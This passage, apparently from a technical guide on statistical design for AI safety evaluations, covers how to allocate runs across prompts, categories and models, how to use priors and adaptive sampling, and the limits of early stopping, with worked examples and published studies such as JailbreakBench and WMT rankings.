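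For accuracy, meaning how often a model's most common answer matched the raters' most common answer, one or very few ratings per item generally worked best. With more ratings per item, the majority answer becomes more reliable for both models, and the worse one catches up. For measures that compared the full distribution of answers, many ratings per item worked better. On the chatbot data, accuracy required 1,000 ratings with one per item, whereas a measure of the full distribution required 500 with 80 per item.

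But 500 ratings at 80 per item cover only about six items. Six conversations can be enough in a simulation where the worse model differs from the better one in a similar way on every item, but they would hardly be enough to judge a chatbot's safety in general. Pandita and colleagues could not afford to check the results against newly collected ratings.

### When the items run out

Many evaluators can't add items because they use a fixed benchmark or have already used every task they have, so they can only choose the number of repeats. For what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, they can drop the between-item term once the model has attempted every item, but the term remains for generalized accuracy.

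Suppose the 200 items from the example are all there are, and each further run costs $5.

| Runs per item | Cost of runs | Standard error on these 200 items | Standard error for similar items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
| 5 | $5,000 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| 20 | $20,000 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 100 | $100,000 | 0.002 | 0.014 |

More repeats cannot bring the standard errors in the last column below √(0.04/200) = 0.014. Going from 5 to 20 repeats halves the standard error for these items but reduces it by only 15% for similar items. An evaluator who cares about performance on requests outside this set would do better to spend the extra $15,000 on new items.

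Between these cases, an evaluator may sample only some items from a fixed set. If the sample contains n of the set's N_pool items, the between-item term for benchmark accuracy is multiplied by (N_pool − n)/(N_pool − 1). This factor is about one half when the evaluator samples half of the items, and the best number of repeats increases as a result.

Published error bars often account only for variation between repeats. According to Messing, the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents on 89 command-line tasks, uses intervals based on the spread between trials of the same task. These intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also included variation from the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. A planner who takes a prior for the variance from published intervals should check which sources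 of variation they include, because an interval based on repeats alone gives no information about σ_b².

### Why one run per item can't certify a score

With a fixed set of items, the formula seems to favour running each item once before repeating any. This estimates the score well, but the evaluator cannot tell how accurate the estimate is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* for a case where the full evaluation would be five runs of each of 880 tasks, and the evaluator can afford only some of those 4,400 runs.

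Suppose the evaluator picks one of the five planned runs at random for each task, and 370 of the 880 selected runs succeed. If all five runs of a task always have the same outcome, the selected runs give the exact score, 42%. If instead exactly two of the five runs succeed on every task, the true score is 40% and the extra successes were luck. Single runs can't distinguish these cases, so an interval that is reliable in both has to contain 42% and 40%, even if 42% is exactly right. With 880 tasks, the interval must therefore be at least about one percentage point wide on average, however the evaluator constructs it.

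Repeating a few tasks distinguishes the two situations. Two different runs of a task disagree 60% of the time if two of every five runs succeed, and never if all five always agree. Cheng and colleagues use 1,100 runs, running each task once and repeating 220 randomly chosen tasks. They choose all the runs before seeing any result, and use the number of disagreements to set the width of the interval. When runs of the same task always agree and the evaluator repeats a fixed share of the tasks, the interval can shrink in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of tasks. With only one run per task, it can shrink only in proportion to 1/√M.

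They tested the plan on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, for 16 combinations of model and settings. They compared its intervals with intervals from 1,100 runs drawn at random from all 4,400, which leaves about a quarter of the tasks with no runs. The plan's intervals were narrower for 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The squared error of the estimated score fell by a median of 87%. With the same runs and the same estimate, an interval that ignored the disagreements was more than twice as wide in the median case.

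The advantage was smaller with fewer repeats. With 15 repeated tasks, the new intervals were narrower for only 9 of the 16 combinations, and by a median of about 3%. Beyond 220 repeats, increasing the budget further added little to the advantage. Plans that skipped some tasks to allow more repeats gave wider intervals than random sampling for all 16 combinations at every budget tested.

Results outside LiveCodeBench were poor. The new interval was narrower than random sampling's in only 6 of 144 conditions on agent tasks and 27 of 528 on long sequences of up to 1,000 responses. The number of tasks may explain part of this. In constructed data where repeated runs of a task always gave the same result and the evaluator repeated about a tenth of the tasks, the new interval was 31% wider than random sampling's with 128 tasks and 34% narrower with 512. Many agent benchmarks have closer to 128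 tasks than 512. The guarantee covers only the planned runs on the chosen tasks, and Cheng and colleagues warn against reading it as a safety guarantee.

An evaluator can apply this idea without the interval. Repeating even a random tenth of the items shows whether runs agree and gives an estimate of σ_w² for the next evaluation.

### Comparing two models on the same items

When the goal is to compare two models, the evaluator should give both the same items. Write σ_d² for the variance, across items, of the difference between the two models' violation rates. With K runs per model on each of N shared items, and the same within-item variance for both models, the variance of the estimated difference is

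Var = (σ_d² + 2σ_w²/K)/N.

If both models have a between-item variance of 0.04 and their rates on individual items have a correlation of 0.9, σ_d² is 2 × 0.04 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.008. With separate items for each model, that term would be 0.08. Sharing items removes 90% of the between-item variance but none of the within-item variance, so it reduces the variance of the difference by only 22% at one run per item, but by 56% at five.

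Wang's calculation for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows the same pattern. For a model that solves half of the problems, a difference must reach about 12 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level when the analysis ignores pairing and uses one answer per problem. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and so does averaging over many answers per problem. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

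Sharing items also raises the best number of repeats. Each item now costs $40 once, and one more repeat costs $10 because both models have to run it. The best K is

√( (40 × 0.24)/(10 × 0.008) ) = 11.

With $26,000, the evaluator can afford to run both models 11 times on each of the same 173 items, and the estimated difference between them has a standard error of 0.013. Spending $13,000 on each model separately, with five runs per item on a different set of 200 items for each, gives a standard error of 0.025. Matching the paired plan without sharing items would cost about 3.7 times as much. If the correlation between the models were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the best number of runs per item would be 5 again. An evaluator who doesn't know the correlation could use 5 runs, because at a correlation of 0.9 this raises the variance by only 13%.

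Miller gives a sample-size formula for working out in advance how small a difference between two models an evaluation can detect with a given number of repeats. Solving the variance formula above for N serves the same purpose. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points at the 5% level, the evaluator in the example needs 779 shared items with one run per model, or 176 with five runs per model. The two plans use similar numbers of runs (1,558 and 1,760), but the single-run plan costs about $39,000, compared with about $16,000 for the five-run plan, because it requires writing more items.

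### One baseline and several versions

A developer often compares several new versions with one existing model, the baseline. Every comparison uses the baseline's results, so the baseline deserves more runs than any one version. Suppose the baseline gets n_0 runs and each of k versions gets n. With equal variances per run, the variance of each difference is proportional to 1/n_0 + 1/n, so the k variances add up to k/n_0 + k/n. This sum has the same form as the one for the three categories, with a weight of k for the baseline and 1 for each version. The best numbers of runs are again proportional to the square roots of the weights, which gives

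n_0 = n·√k.

With four versions and 3,000 runs, the baseline gets 1,000 runs and each version gets 500. The variance of each comparison is 10% lower than with an equal split of 600 runs each. With nine versions, the baseline gets 750 runs and each version gets 250, and the variance is 20% lower than with an equal split. All the comparisons share the baseline, so if it produces too many violations by chance, every version looks better than it is. The larger baseline makes the comparisons less dependent on one another. With four versions, the correlation between two comparisons falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

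When all the models attempt the same items, the rule applies to repeats. With 30 runs per item, the developer would run the baseline 10 times and each of the four versions 5 times, instead of running all five models 6 times each. In the example with σ_d² = 0.008, this lowers the variance of each comparison by 8%.

Prior information about variances can change the best ratio of baseline runs to runs of each version. If a baseline run has variance σ_0² and a run of any of the k versions has variance σ_1², the best ratio is n_0/n = √k × σ_0/σ_1. A developer who expects four versions to violate much less often than the baseline, with a within-item variance of 0.04 instead of 0.12, should run the baseline about 3.5 times as often as each version. If no model is the baseline and every pair matters equally, equal shares are best when the variances are equal.

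### Choosing which models to test

Sometimes there are too many models to test them all. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a model can score on each of six benchmarks given the computation used to pre-train it. They defined this *capability boundary* as the score that 98% of models with the same amount of pre-training computation don't exceed, and modeled it as an S-shaped curve with four parameters. Fitting the curve to every model in a large public leaderboard would mean evaluating thousands, so they asked how few would be enough.

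Their method chooses the models before anyone evaluates them:

1. Make an initial guess at the curve's four parameters.
2. For each candidate model, calculate how much the curve at that model's level of computation would move if each parameter changed. These numbers give the model's contribution to the information matrix.
3. Judge a set of models by the average variance of the fitted curve over the range of computation, with a bonus for spreading the models evenly over that range. Statisticians call a design that minimises this average variance *I-optimal*.
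4. Add models one at a time, always choosing the one with the largest gain per unit of cost, until the budget runs out. The cost of a model is its number of parameters, which serves as a stand-in for the price of running it.

The test was whether a curve fitted to the chosen models would describe the models released in the next period. The error fell quickly as the budget grew and levelled off at between 20% and 50% of the cost of evaluating everything. With about 20%, the curves were close to those from the full data. For GPQA (difficult science questions) and MUSR (reasoning), 5% was enough. Because these are percentages of cost, a 20% budget can cover many more than 20% of the models if it goes mostly to small ones.

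This is a point-guess design, but its bonus for spreading the models out offers some protection against a bad guess, because the bonus doesn't depend on the assumed curve.

A safety evaluator could use the same method to estimate how violation rates change with model size, if a smooth curve describes them well. The method requires testing fewer models because it assumes that untested models lie near the curve. That assumption is reasonable for a boundary fitted to thousands of models, but a safety evaluator may be looking for the one model that behaves unlike its neighbours, and the design gives no reason to test it.

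## Changing the allocation as results arrive

Spending the budget in batches lets an evaluator use early results to allocate later runs, which is impossible if all 3,000 runs are committed in advance. After each batch, the evaluator updates the prior with the results and uses the updated distribution as the prior for allocating the next batch, with the same formulas as before. The simplest version is a pilot followed by a main evaluation, with the allocation revised once in between.

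Allocating runs in batches can largely correct for a badly wrong prior. In the earlier case, the experts had the order of the three categories backwards, with insults succeeding 0.5% of the time and weapons requests 30%, so their allocation gave the average rate 4.3 times the minimum variance. If the evaluator instead allocates only the first 1,000 runs in the experts' proportions, insults get 614, phishing 292 and weapons 94. The 94 weapons runs produce about 28 violations, whereas the experts expected at most one. If the evaluator estimates the rates accurately from this batch and allocates the other 2,000 runs accordingly, the final variance is only about 7% above the minimum. It stays above the minimum because insults have already received more than twice the 283 runs they should have received in total.

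How long a prior keeps its influence depends on its width and on how common violations are. A normal prior with standard deviation σ in log-odds carries as much information as

1/(σ²·p(1−p))

runs. For insults at 30% with σ = 0.5, that is 19 runs. For weapons at 0.5% with σ = 1.27, it is about 125, so the prior would still outweigh a first batch of 94. Like a small pilot, such a batch will probably contain no weapons violations at all. Updating therefore makes the first prior matter much less when violations are common enough to appear early, and not much less when they are rare. It makes no difference at all in a category that the prior has left without runs, which is one reason to reserve a share of the budget for every category.

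### Choosing the next prompt

Kher and colleagues revise the plan after every run. Unlike BayesAME, which treats a model's result on an item as fixed, their method gives each prompt its own pass rate θ, the probability that a run shows the wanted behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. The prior for θ is a *Beta distribution*, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. After r passes in n runs, the distribution becomes

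Beta(α + r, β + n − r),

so the parameters act like counts of earlier passes and failures. A Beta(1, 1) prior is flat and counts for as much as two runs.

The quantity to estimate is the number of prompts whose pass rate exceeds a threshold, say 90%. Let γ be the current probability that a prompt's pass rate is below the threshold. If the prompts are independent, the variance of the number is the sum of γ(1−γ) over all prompts, and a run changes only the term for its own prompt. The evaluator can work out in advance what γ would become after a pass (γ₁) or a failure (γ₀). With θ̂ as the current mean of the pass rate, the expected fall in variance is

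γ(1−γ) − [θ̂·γ₁(1−γ₁) + (1−θ̂)·γ₀(1−γ₀)].

The *greedy* rule runs the prompt with the largest expected fall. The table shows this rule applied to four prompts with flat priors and a threshold of 90%.

| Results so far | Chance that the pass rate is above 90% | Variance now | Expected fall from one more run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.090 | 0.008 |
| 5 passes | 47% | 0.249 | 0.017 |
| 4 passes, 1 failure | 11% | 0.101 | 0.003 |
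| 5 failures | Almost 0% | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The next run goes to the prompt with five passes. Its pass rate is about as likely to be above 90% as below, and a single failure would make a rate above 90% unlikely.

To test the greedy rule, Kher and colleagues collected many runs of every prompt and replayed them in 1,000 simulated evaluations, comparing the rule with cycling through the prompts in order. On two agent benchmarks, GAIA and ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation), the greedy rule needed 43–44% fewer runs on average to reach the same error. On GAIA alone it needed 40% fewer runs, or about 9 per question instead of 15. These tests were small, with 27 GAIA questions and 15 household tasks.

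The savings also depend on the reference used to measure error. Kher and colleagues used their own model's estimate from all the stored runs. After 10 runs per prompt, cycling had 3.4 times the greedy rule's error on GAIA and 3.0 times on ALFWorld. When they instead used the number of prompts whose observed pass rate exceeded the threshold, the ratios fell to 1.11 and 1.02. They reasonably argue that this count is noisy because it rests on 20 runs per prompt. Even so, the agent results are evidence that the greedy rule reaches the model's final estimate sooner, but only weak evidence that it gets closer to the true answer. On MT-Bench, which had more stored runs, the ratio was about 1.4 with either reference.

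On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, the rule saved nothing at a threshold of 95%. The tested model, GPT-4o mini, refused nearly all the prompts nearly every time. With a flat prior, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a refusal rate is above 95%, so almost every prompt needed many runs and there were none to move to other prompts. At a threshold of 80%, 13 refusals are enough, and the rule could concentrate runs on the few doubtful prompts. It saved 54–84% at thresholds of 80% or lower, but safety evaluators usually want stricter thresholds.

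### How much the Beta prior mattered

Kher and colleagues repeated the evaluations with five priors, Beta(a, a) with a equal to 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. All five are centred on 50%, and a smaller a puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. For each prior they calculated the average error in the estimated number of prompts above the threshold, this time against the simple count. The table gives the difference, in prompts, between the largest and smallest of the five errors.

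| Benchmark | Greedy, 2 runs per prompt | Cycling, 2 runs per prompt | Greedy, 5 runs per prompt | Cycling, 5 runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (27 prompts) | 4.2 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ALFWorld (15) | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| MT-Bench (80) | 6.9 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| JailbreakBench (100) | 69.5 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 60.4 |

On the first three benchmarks, the choice of prior matters less as runs accumulate, and the greedy rule doesn't make the estimate more dependent on it. On JailbreakBench the prior decides the answer, because five runs per prompt give little evidence about whether a refusal rate is above 95%. After five refusals in a row, a flat prior gives a 26% chance that it is, while Beta(0.1, 0.1) gives 89%. Over the 95 or so prompts that the model refuses reliably, that difference adds up to about 60 prompts, which is the gap in the table for cycling.

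All five priors are also symmetric, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a confident but wrong prior, such as an expert's belief that a model refuses 99% of weapons requests when it refuses 80%.

The greedy rule also delays testing some prompts. After 100 runs on the 100 JailbreakBench prompts, it had tried only 26 of them, and it needed about 400 runs to try them all. Until a prompt is tried, its estimate comes only from the prior.

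When the goal is to compare two models, a separate greedy rule for each would run them on different prompts, which could account for part of the measured difference. Kher and colleagues therefore add the two models' expected falls in variance for each prompt and run both models on the prompt with the largest sum. In a simulation with 50 prompts and 25 runs per model, this joint rule picked the better model 84% of the time, compared with 73% for cycling through the prompts. Separate greedy rules picked the better model 92% of the time, but they gave the two models identical runs in only 6% of simulations.

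### Deciding when to stop

An evaluator may not need to choose individual prompts if the estimate for a whole group is already precise enough. While an evaluation runs, the UK AI Security Institute's software package optstop, which Pilditch describes, regularly calculates a 97% interval for the average rate of each group of items, such as one model on one task. It stops testing a group once the interval is narrower than a limit the evaluator sets. A limit of 0.05 means an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points either way. A similar check ends the repeats of a single item, and a fallback ends testing when the interval has stopped shrinking. The evaluator can then use the remaining runs on groups that are still uncertain.

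The default prior for a group's typical item is a normal curve in log-odds, centred on a 50% rate with a standard deviation of 1.5. Pilditch estimates that at moderate rates, results from 10 to 20 items override a wrong centre. More data is needed when violations are rare. A rate of 0.5% is three and a half standard deviations from the centre, and there the prior carries as much information as about 90 runs, compared with about 2 runs at 50%. An evaluator with earlier results can move the centre to match them. For numerical stability, the model also keeps every item's rate between 0.25% and 99.75%, so it can't distinguish a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

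Pilditch tested the package in nine settings that combined three kinds of score (yes/no, graded and continuous) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items and 10 runs per item. Pilditch ran all 2,000 while the package recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping early would have removed 57–97% of the runs, and the shortened evaluations gave scores within 0.006 of the full ones on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest difference was 0.022.

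Part of that saving comes from the generous original plan. Cutting it to one run per item would alone have removed 90% of the runs, and Pilditch expects smaller savings from leaner plans. He also drew random samples of the same size as the shortened evaluations, and for yes/no scores their averages were within 0.017 of the full result. The package therefore helps mostly by finding a sufficient number of runs without the evaluator having to guess the rate first.

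Early stopping is riskier for rare behaviour, because a short run of safe answers can look like a precise result. To guard against this, when the estimated rate is below 1%, the package multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit, so a limit of 0.05 effectively becomes 0.01. None of the nine settings triggered this rule, because the lowest score was about 5%.

Pilditch tested the caution rule separately on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the factor of five, the package stopped after 120 runs and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With it, the package stopped after 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. Factors of 10 and 50 used most of the 2,000 runs for little extra accuracy. But for this test Pilditch raised the level at which caution begins from 1% to 10%. If the package compares that level with its own estimate, the default setting might not have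 helped, since 2.7% is above 1%.

The rule also applies only to low scores, because it exists to catch rare successes on hard tasks. If a safety evaluator scores a refusal as 1, the averages will be near 100%, where the package stops early without extra caution. Scoring a violation as 1 instead puts the averages near 0%, where the rule applies.

Stopping a group can also leave items untested. In the setting with the largest saving, the package stopped after 54 runs and left at least 146 of the 200 items untested. The average barely changed, but an evaluator looking for the one request that always gets through would have missed it about three times in four.

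### Moving runs between models

Evaluators comparing many models can take runs away from those that are clearly out of contention. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as *best-arm identification*, a problem from the study of multi-armed bandits (repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs). Each model is an arm, and pulling an arm means paying a person to rate that model's output on one more item. The aim is to get the top of the ranking right, so each model m has a weight ω_m for how much its position matters.

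Under their theorem, the evaluator should allocate ratings in proportion to √ω_m. The theorem assumes that the scores of all models have the same variance per item and that errors in their averages are independent and normal. If ranking uncertainty means the weighted sum of the variances of the models' average scores, Σ ω_m·σ²/n_m, the result follows from the same argument that gave the best allocation for the three categories of harmful requests. With equal weights, equal shares are best. With weights of 1/rank², each model's share is proportional to 1/rank, so 3,000 ratings of four models would split into 1,440, 720, 480 and 360. The evaluator doesn't know the ranks in advance, so the rule uses the current ranking and updates it as ratings arrive. A safety evaluator could rank the models from the highest violation rate to the lowest, so that the most dangerous models get the most ratings.

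The square-root rule ignores how far apart the models are. It keeps giving the leader the most ratings even when nobody doubts who the leader is. Zouhar and colleagues therefore propose a rule that minimises confusion between models. The probability that models a and b are in the right order is approximately

P = Φ( |μ_a − μ_b| / √(σ_a²/n_a + σ_b²/n_b) ),

where μ_a and μ_b are the current averages. The rule recalculates P for every pair as if model a had one more rating, weights the improvements by ω_a·ω_b, and picks the model with the largest total.

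Suppose three models average 0.80, 0.78 and 0.60 after 50 ratings each, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The chance that the top two are in the right order is only 66%, while the third is almost certainly last. With weights of 1/rank², one more rating of either of the top two is worth about 300 times as much as one more rating of the third. The 1/rank rule would still give the third model 18% of the ratings. The formula works poorly when two averages are exactly equal, because P is then 50% with or without the extra rating. The rule therefore assigns no benefit to running either model, although the evaluator knows least about their order.

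Zouhar and colleagues replayed 290,000 human ratings from 37 translation contests at WMT, an annual machine translation competition, between 2023 and 2025. The contests averaged 15 systems and 570 items. Every simulated evaluation began with five items for each system. The table shows how well each method's ranking agreed with the full results, averaged over many budget sizes. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and the top ranks count most.

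| Allocation | Agreement with the full ranking |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.924 |
| Shares proportional to 1/rank | 0.951 |
| Confusion-minimising rule | 0.950 |
| Greedy choice with access to the full results | 0.951 |

The adaptive rules removed about a third of the disagreement that equal shares left. The simpler rule did as well as the one that takes the gaps into account, and both came close to a rule that was given the answers. These results depend on a random order of items. When every system started with the easiest items, systems with few ratings had inflated averages, and agreement for the 1/rank rule fell to 0.849, below the 0.873 for equal shares. Adding an estimate of each item's difficulty raised agreement for the 1/rank rule to 0.903.

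### Repeated queries to a judge

The same idea applies when a language model grades the answers and its score for the same answer varies between queries. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) send each new query to the answer with the largest ratio of estimated score variance to number of queries so far. They want to limit the worst error on any single answer, so the number of queries per answer ends up proportional to its score variance, rather than to its standard deviation as in Neyman allocation.

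In simulations with 1,000 answers, two judges and four qualities such as helpfulness, the method's worst error with 50,000 queries was 16–36% lower than when the queries were divided equally. Saha and colleagues say that the method reaches the same error as equal division with about half the queries. In four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, 50,000 adaptive queries matched or beat 100,000 equally divided ones. In the other four, they came close or fell somewhat short.

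The method must start with equal shares to estimate the variances, and this phase took 20,164 queries, 40% of the smaller budget. Its length depends on a confidence setting that the researchers tuned on the same experiments. When a different setting shortened the phase to 10,807 queries, the advantage over equal shares was gone by 50,000 queries. An evaluator who wants only an average score has less to gain, since repeated ratings of the same answer contributed almost nothing to the variance in Messing's safety data.

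### What adaptive sampling does to the reported result

A standard 95% interval assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance. An evaluator who compares two identical models in five equal batches, tests all the results so far at the 5% level after each batch, and stops at the first significant result will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time.

Adaptive choices can bias a simple average as well. Suppose an evaluator runs a prompt at most twice and stops at the first violation. If the true violation rate is 50%, the observed rate is 100% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 0% a quarter of the time, which averages 62.5%. The greedy rule can also bias averages because it tends to abandon a prompt after early failures, so prompts that failed by chance don't get the extra runs that would correct their averages.

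Bayesian updating avoids part of this problem because the updated distribution depends on the prior and the results, not on why each run was made. Kher and colleagues therefore say that their distributions, unlike fixed-sample intervals, stay valid when earlier results determine the next run. But this validity depends on the prior. If the true rates were drawn from it, 95% intervals would contain 95% of them however the evaluator chose the runs, but there is no such guarantee if the prior is wrong. Pilditch also notes that the argument doesn't strictly cover optstop's checks on single items, where the prior depends on the data, although the prior's influence fades quickly.

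An interval that is valid in this sense can still omit a source of uncertainty. Pilditch simulated yes/no evaluations with a fixed number of runs and found that 94% intervals contained the true population rate only about 80% of the time. The likely reason is that the intervals describe what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, while the true rate is a generalized accuracy. With the simulation's 10 runs per item, variation between runs and variation between items contributed equally to the variance, so an interval that covers only the variation between runs should contain the true rate about 82% of the time. Stopping when such an interval is narrow therefore ensures precision only for the items in the test.

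To publish a violation rate that doesn't depend on the prior, the evaluator can use the first batch to set the allocation and calculate the rate from later runs alone. Ordinary confidence intervals apply to those runs once the plan for them is fixed. Discarding a first batch of 300 runs out of 3,000 raises the variance by about 11%. Alternatively, the evaluator can use a test designed for continuous monitoring, such as the betting test that Zhou and colleagues use.

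### When results come too late

The greedy rule uses the result of each run to choose the next, so the runs must happen one after another. The delay hardly matters for short questions, but an agent may work on a task for hours. If a GAIA run took an hour, the greedy rule's 243 runs would take about ten days, while the fixed plan's 405 runs could all finish in an hour on enough machines. An evaluator with a release date may prefer to pay for the extra 162 runs.

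If the greedy rule has to choose 20 parallel runs at once, it will choose the same prompt 20 times, because its scores don't change until a result arrives. One remedy is *Thompson sampling*, which draws a random pass rate for each prompt from its current distribution and acts as if the draws were true. Repeating the draws for each run in a batch can favour different prompts, which spreads the runs out. Kher and colleagues found Thompson sampling slightly less efficient than the greedy rule, but they simulated one run at a time, when spreading runs out has little value.

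Runs already in progress when a stopping rule triggers still cost money. In one live test of optstop, the rule triggered at run 247, but the evaluation ended at run 259 because other runs were still in progress. Twelve extra runs are expensive if they are long agent tasks.

Conditions can also change during a long adaptive evaluation. If a provider updates the model halfway through, the categories that get most of their runs late are tested on a different model from the others. Zouhar and colleagues warn that human raters may also become stricter as weak systems drop out and the outputs they see improve. Keeping every model in the rotation reduces this change in the raters. Rules that set shares of the budget, such as 1/rank, suit parallel work better than rules that pick single runs, because the shares change little while a few results are outstanding. The 2026 WMT contest used dynamic sampling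 of this kind with human raters, live and at full scale.

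## Protecting the evaluation from a wrong prior

Revising the allocation as results arrive corrects for a wrong prior only where violations are common enough to show up early. For rare behaviour, the evaluator has to allow for a wrong prior before the first run. The most useful precaution, which requires no extra runs, is to use the prior to set the number of runs in each category but calculate the reported rates from the results alone.

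### Why a wrong allocation doesn't bias the rate

If r_i of the n_i runs in category i are violations, the estimated rate is r_i/n_i. If the evaluator fixes n_i in advance, the average of this estimate over many repetitions of the evaluation is the true rate p_i, whatever the value of n_i. The prior affects only n_i, so a wrong prior changes the estimate's variance, p_i(1−p_i)/n_i, but not its average. When the experts had the order of the three categories backwards, the variance of the average rate was 4.3 times the minimum.

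This argument holds only if the evaluator weights the categories correctly, by calculating each category's rate first and then averaging those rates. Suppose the true rates are 30%, 5% and 0.5%, so that the equally weighted average is 11.8%. If the evaluator instead divides all violations by all runs, the same model will get about 19.9% with the allocation that is best for estimating the average rate (1,841, 876 and 283 runs), and about 4.6% with the one that is best for estimating the separate log-odds (313, 657 and 2,030 runs).

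The same mistake can happen inside a category. If a tenth of the weapons prompts are tricky and produce violations in 4% of runs, while the rest do so in about 0.1%, the category's rate is 0.5%. A planner who gives the tricky prompts half of the runs, expecting them to be informative, will see violations in about 2.1% of runs. The evaluator can correct this by weighting each result by the inverse of its prompt's chance of selection, which requires recording those chances.

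Weighting cannot correct for a category that has no runs. Leaving out weapons, for example, would raise the average from 11.8% to 17.5%, the average of the other two categories. Adaptive sampling is another exception because, as explained earlier, it can bias the simple average.

The argument is also exact only for rates. Estimates of log-odds and of ratios of coefficients are unbiased only in large samples, so an allocation that leaves a category with few violations can distort them. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate also fails when no violations occur, because its width is then zero. Exact binomial intervals avoid this problem and get wider as n_i falls.

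### Separate priors for planning and analysis

Several groups of statisticians have separated the two uses of a prior, but they name them differently. Wang and Gelfand (2002), in *A Simulation-based Approach to Bayesian Sample Size Determination*, call the design prior the "sampling" prior and the analysis prior the "fitting" prior. Although they acknowledge that planners often have useful information, they encourage a vague fitting prior so that the data drive the conclusions. To choose a sample size, they simulate the study many times, drawing the true values from the sampling prior and analysing the simulated data with the fitting prior.

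Wang and Gelfand treat the sampling prior as a "what if" assumption and suggest trying several. Sahu and Smith (2006) use this pair of priors for clinical trials and financial audits, with an expert's beliefs as the sampling prior and a general-purpose distribution for the analysis. An audit resembles a safety evaluation because the auditor checks a limited number of items and must bound the risk of a wrong decision.

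According to *Bayesian sample size determination for multi-site replication studies*, the design prior can describe either the effects the researcher expects or the effects they would find interesting to detect. An evaluator who expects a violation rate of 0.1% but would act on 1% can therefore plan around 1%.

A vague analysis prior still needs care when data are scarce. *Bayesian design and analysis of external pilot trials for complex interventions* warns that such a prior can have a considerable effect in a small trial, and advises against extreme defaults that put too much weight on implausible values. In the JailbreakBench test, for example, the choice among five symmetric Beta priors largely decided the answer.

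Keeping the priors separate doesn't protect the planning itself. Tarek (2026), in *A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design*, distinguishes a designer's prior from a modeler's prior and explains what goes wrong when one wrong prior serves as both. Expected information gain can never be negative, but this guarantees little because it is an average over the results that the prior itself predicts. If the prior is wrong, that average may have little to do with how much the experimenter would learn.

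In a safety evaluation, this matters most when the evaluator is confident beforehand that a behaviour is rare. If the evaluator considers violation rates of 0.01% and 0.1% equally likely, one run has an expected information gain of 0.0003 bits, about 1/270 of the gain when the candidates were 1% and 20%. A planner who maximises expected information will therefore use the runs elsewhere, and will miss the most surprising result available if the true rate is 5%.

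### How much a wrong prior costs

*On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* examines a design based on a guessed baseline of 3 and slope of 3, when the true values may follow any of six priors. All six have the same mean as the guess. Three are narrow (each parameter between 2 and 4, for instance) and three are wide (between −2 and 8). The table gives the efficiency of this design relative to the best design for each kind of prior.

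| Type of outcome | Narrow priors | Wide priors |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no (logistic model) | Over 99.99% | 93–94% |
| Counts (Poisson model) | 100% | 91–92% |
| Positive amounts (gamma model) | 100% | 100% |

An efficiency of 93% means that the experimenter needs about 8% more runs. The gamma result is exact because the same two settings are best for every possible parameter value. These losses are small partly because the guess is at the centre of every prior. The study measures how much efficiency is lost by ignoring uncertainty around a good guess, for one factor and one pair of values. It doesn't test a guess that is wrong on average.

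Walker, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *D-efficient or deficient?*, tested wrong guesses by simulating surveys in which travellers choose between two trips that differ in time and cost. The surveys were meant to estimate what an hour of travel time is worth. Each design had 200 questions, and the informed designs used a prior of $20 an hour, while the true value ranged from $0 to $100. The point-guess design was the most efficient when the true value was between $10 and $30. It was the least efficient below $5 and above $40, and its estimates became much worse above $50.

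The design fails because its questions split respondents evenly only if their true values are near the prior. Someone who values an hour at $60 will accept nearly every offer to save half an hour for $10, so the answers show little except that the value is above $20 an hour.

A Bayesian design with a prior standard deviation of $6 deteriorated at about $50, as the point-guess design did. Widening the standard deviation to $12 delayed this until about $80, roughly where the random and orthogonal designs deteriorated. Both points were about five standard deviations from the prior's centre. Two-stage designs, which used 50 or 200 of 1,000 responses to estimate a prior, did better than the one-stage zero-effect design at extreme values and worse at moderate ones.

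The best all-round design in Walker and colleagues' comparison was an orthogonal design without the questions in which one trip was both faster and cheaper. It used only the knowledge that people dislike slow and expensive trips. An evaluator could similarly drop prompts that every earlier model refused, but this is risky because a new model may fail on those prompts.

Walker and colleagues also found that the estimates stayed unbiased over a wide range of true values, though the standard errors for the informed designs were too large to confirm this above $60 or $80. Ferrini and Scarpa (2007), in *Designs with a priori information for nonmarket valuation with choice experiments*, did find bias. They simulated surveys about payments for protecting rural landscapes, with 550 samples for each combination of conditions. They compared four designs: a "shifted" design that assumes zero effects,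 a point-guess design, and two Bayesian designs, one with a weak prior and one with a prior from a pilot.

With good prior information, the pilot-based Bayesian design did best at all three sample sizes. With 250 or more responses, it also did best when the analyst fitted a different model from the one that generated the data. When the prior information was wrong, the ranking reversed. The shifted design was the most robust, and bias grew with the amount of information the design used, even though the analyst fitted the right model.

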